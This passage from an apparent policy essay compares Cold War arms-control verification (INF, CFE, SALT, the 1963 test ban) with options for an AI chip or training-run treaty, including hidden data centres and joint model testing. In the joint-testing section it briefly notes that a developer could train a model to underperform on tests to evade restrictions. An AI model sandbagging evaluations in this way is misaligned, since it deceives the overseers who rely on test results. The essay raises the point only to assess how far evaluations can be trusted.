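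A limit of zero makes such suspicions easier to tolerate because any missile found is a violation. Under a limit of 500, a satellite photograph of one missile proves a violation only if analysts can also locate 500 others. A hidden force is also less useful if its crews can never train in the open or test-fire a missile.

The ban probably also eased the trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors may learn how to attack a missile base, but that knowledge has little value if the missiles will soon be scrapped. Moscow had resisted intrusive inspection for decades, but by July 1987 it had accepted much of the American plan in principle. The change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev mattered at least as much as the form of the treaty.

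Neither advantage applies to AI chips. No government would agree to have none, so a photograph of a data centre would not prove a violation, and the chips an inspector saw would remain in use. Inspectors could verify the number of chips at a declared site by reading serial numbers and comparing them with sales records. But to find out what the chips were being used for, they might need access to the training runs of companies whose methods are worth billions of dollars.

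Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring declared sites is technically feasible because inspectors could, in the worst case, have the power cut off. Finding undeclared sites is the hardest part. They expect satellites to find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 megawatts and need large cooling towers or chillers. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. If a government deliberately hid its chips, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 could go unnoticed. The threshold of 10,000 comes from a single study that used public images, so intelligence agencies may do better.

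### Sign first and reconcile later

In the Vienna talks, NATO insisted for years on settling the number of soldiers before signing anything. The next negotiation produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed on 19 November 1990 while the Soviet data were still in dispute.

The treaty limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. When it signed, the Soviet Union declared about 64,000 tanks, artillery pieces and armoured vehicles in that area, down from about 142,000 in 1988. Western governments thought the declaration left out between 20,000 and 40,000 items. The treaty gave the parties 90 days to correct their data and set up a joint commission to deal with disagreements.

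That part of the dispute soon disappeared. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had already explained in a letter how much equipment had left the area or changed hands since 1988, and the November declaration matched his figures. In January 1991 American intelligence concluded that the real discrepancy was probably 2,000 to 3,000 items.

A disagreement about the rules caused more trouble, although it involved less equipment. Moscow had transferred three army divisions to the navy's coastal forces and claimed that their weapons no longer counted under the treaty. James Woolsey, the American negotiator, told the Soviet defence minister that Washington would accept this only "over my dead body". In February Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

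The sides reached a compromise after a Soviet general visited Washington in May. The divisions stayed with the navy, but the Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert as many weapons elsewhere as the divisions had, including 933 tanks. It also promised to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. On 18 June 1991, the other 21 states accepted the Soviet statement as binding, and Bush submitted the treaty to the Senate three weeks later.

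The parties could sign before settling the Soviet count because the treaty set absolute limits, which stayed the same whatever the count turned out to be. Inspections would test the data later, and because the Senate had not yet voted, Washington could still refuse to ratify if Moscow did not correct its position. A government that ratifies before the count is finished loses much of that leverage. The Soviet Union was also losing control of Eastern Europe and had strong reasons to want good relations with the West, which may explain the compromise better than the treaty's procedures do.

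An AI agreement could start from an agreed range and correct it later. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power, and the parties can agree only that China has between 12 and 30. They sign a freeze that provisionally allows China 20, and each side declares its chips and admits inspectors within a year. If the inspectors find that China had 26 units when it signed, the parties need a rule for what happens next.

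- If the limit rises to 26, China loses nothing by having had more chips than expected. Both sides then have a reason to buy as many as they can before signing.
- If the limit stays at 20, China must scrap six units. A government that expects this has a reason to obstruct the inspectors.
- If the treaty lets the limit move by at most four units, it rises to 24 and China scraps two. Had the inspectors found only 12, the limit would have fallen to 16, and China could have added four.

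The last rule leaves part of the problem unsolved, but both governments know the worst outcome before they sign, because China's limit cannot be lower than 16 or higher than 24. The count would have to be as of a fixed date, and dated sales records would help count the chips that China had bought legally.

A range reveals less than a declaration when an agreement is signed, because neither side has to give its own figure. But it may still show how good a government's intelligence is. If Washington insisted on a range of 18 to 20, Beijing would infer that the Americans had excellent sources and look for them. If Washington proposed a wide range, Beijing would infer that it could hide a good deal. The Americans revealed something about their intelligence this way in 1972, when their mistaken submarine estimates reached Moscow.

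### Limit acts instead of stocks

In the partial test ban of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed not to explode nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space or under water. The ban needed no baseline because the three countries did not have to say how many weapons they had or which of them was ahead.

This was possible because a country could detect most of the banned explosions from outside its rival's territory, for instance by sampling the air for radioactive dust. Small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted seven a year, and Moscow offered three. The treaty left out underground tests, which both sides continued.

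Americans still argued about which side the ban would hurt more. Critics said that the Soviets had learned more from their very large explosions of 1961 and 1962, and that the ban would stop the United States from catching up. The Joint Chiefs supported the ban on condition that the government continue a vigorous programme of underground tests. Some senators voted against the treaty because of the dispute over the balance, but the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

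The closest AI equivalent is an absolute limit on training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The same limits would apply to every country, so negotiators would not need to know how many chips China has or how many months it is behind.

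The proposed limit is strict. Grok 4's training run was about 500 times the limit, and that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, was about four times the limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, suggests a ban on runs above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the proposed limit, and registration of runs above 10²⁵. Negotiators would have to choose a number, but they could argue about how dangerous a model of a given size would be instead of what each side has.

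The United States would lose more than China, because the agreement gives up the American technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Companies could go on using existing models, and the best closed ones are American, but the United States would lose most of the benefit of its extra chips for training. If an H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 1,000 of them can complete the largest permitted training run in about a month, so a country with 2 million chips could train models as large as a country with 14 million could. Americans who expect the lead to grow without a treaty would see this as a large concession, while those who expect China to catch up soon would see a much smaller one, so the dispute over whether the lead will grow or shrink would return when the Senate considered the treaty.

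The dispute over hidden chips becomes more serious under a training limit, because the absolute number of hidden chips matters. Small errors have fairly little effect on a ratio, since 100,000 undeclared H100-equivalents would be less than 4 percent of China's estimated stock. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach each proposed limit, at the same speed per chip.

| H100-equivalents at the hidden site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
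|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |

Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and would have governments locate existing chips. They do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. A treaty with no baseline in its formula would thus need a more complete inventory than one that sets a ratio.

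A limit of 10²⁷ would be much easier to enforce, since a site would need tens of thousands of chips to break it within a few years. It would also restrict less, because it is twice the size of the largest known run. Better algorithms would weaken either limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so they would restrict AI research. Verifying such a restriction would be even harder than verifying the chips.

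The test ban was easier to verify because an explosion in the atmosphere can be detected around the world. From outside, a data centre training an AI model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The test ban is therefore a useful comparison for the wording of an AI treaty but not for its verification.

### Test the models together

American and Chinese experts could also try to settle which country is ahead by giving both countries' models the same tests. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows that two governments can test a model together when anyone can download it, though Britain and the United States are close allies.

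A joint test would add the most, and also reveal the most, if it covered models that a developer has not released, because outsiders know least about them. A government that learned how well its rival's best model could break into computers would know how urgently to strengthen its defences and which attacks to expect. The tests themselves could also give away secrets, since a task that requires a model to exploit an unknown software flaw would reveal the flaw to the other side.

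A low score would be hard to trust, because a developer can train a model to do badly on certain tasks or submit a weaker model than its best. A rule that restricted whoever was ahead would give both sides a reason to do this. High scores are better evidence, because a developer cannot easily fake a model's ability to solve a hard problem whose answer the developer has never seen.

Even honest scores would make a poor baseline, since they have no true zero and soon go out of date. Joint tests seem better suited to deciding which models need safeguards, because testers then need to know only whether a model can do something dangerous, not which country is ahead.

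### The methods compared

| Method | Treaty | What made it possible | What stayed in dispute | AI version | What a state might want to hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write in a number | SALT I, 1972 | Satellites could watch shipyards, and the freeze was short | Which submarines counted, and what the Soviets would have built anyway | A generous fixed limit on chips | Little at signature, more once checks on new chips begin |
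| Declare and accept | SALT II, 1979 | Satellites had already counted the launchers | The quality of the missiles | National totals for each type of chip | Smuggled chips, and computing power for intelligence agencies |
| Declare and inspect | INF, 1987 | Both sides gave up the whole class of missiles | Whether spare missiles remained | Inspectors at declared data centres | Training methods, and the location of important sites |
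| Sign first, reconcile later | CFE, 1990 | Absolute limits, inspections and a pending Senate vote | Which units counted | An agreed range with a capped correction | How much each side's intelligence knows |
| Limit acts | Partial test ban, 1963 | Other countries could detect the banned tests | Which side lost more | A ban on training runs above a fixed size | Hidden chips, and what monitored chips are doing |
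| Test together | None | – | – | Joint evaluation of models | Unreleased models, and flaws known only to one side |

The capped correction looks like the most practical of these methods for a limit on computing power, because the parties could sign before agreeing on a count and would know how much they could lose. It would work best if it covered only chips inside each country, where estimates are closest, and were made before ratification, as in 1991. Each government would still have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.
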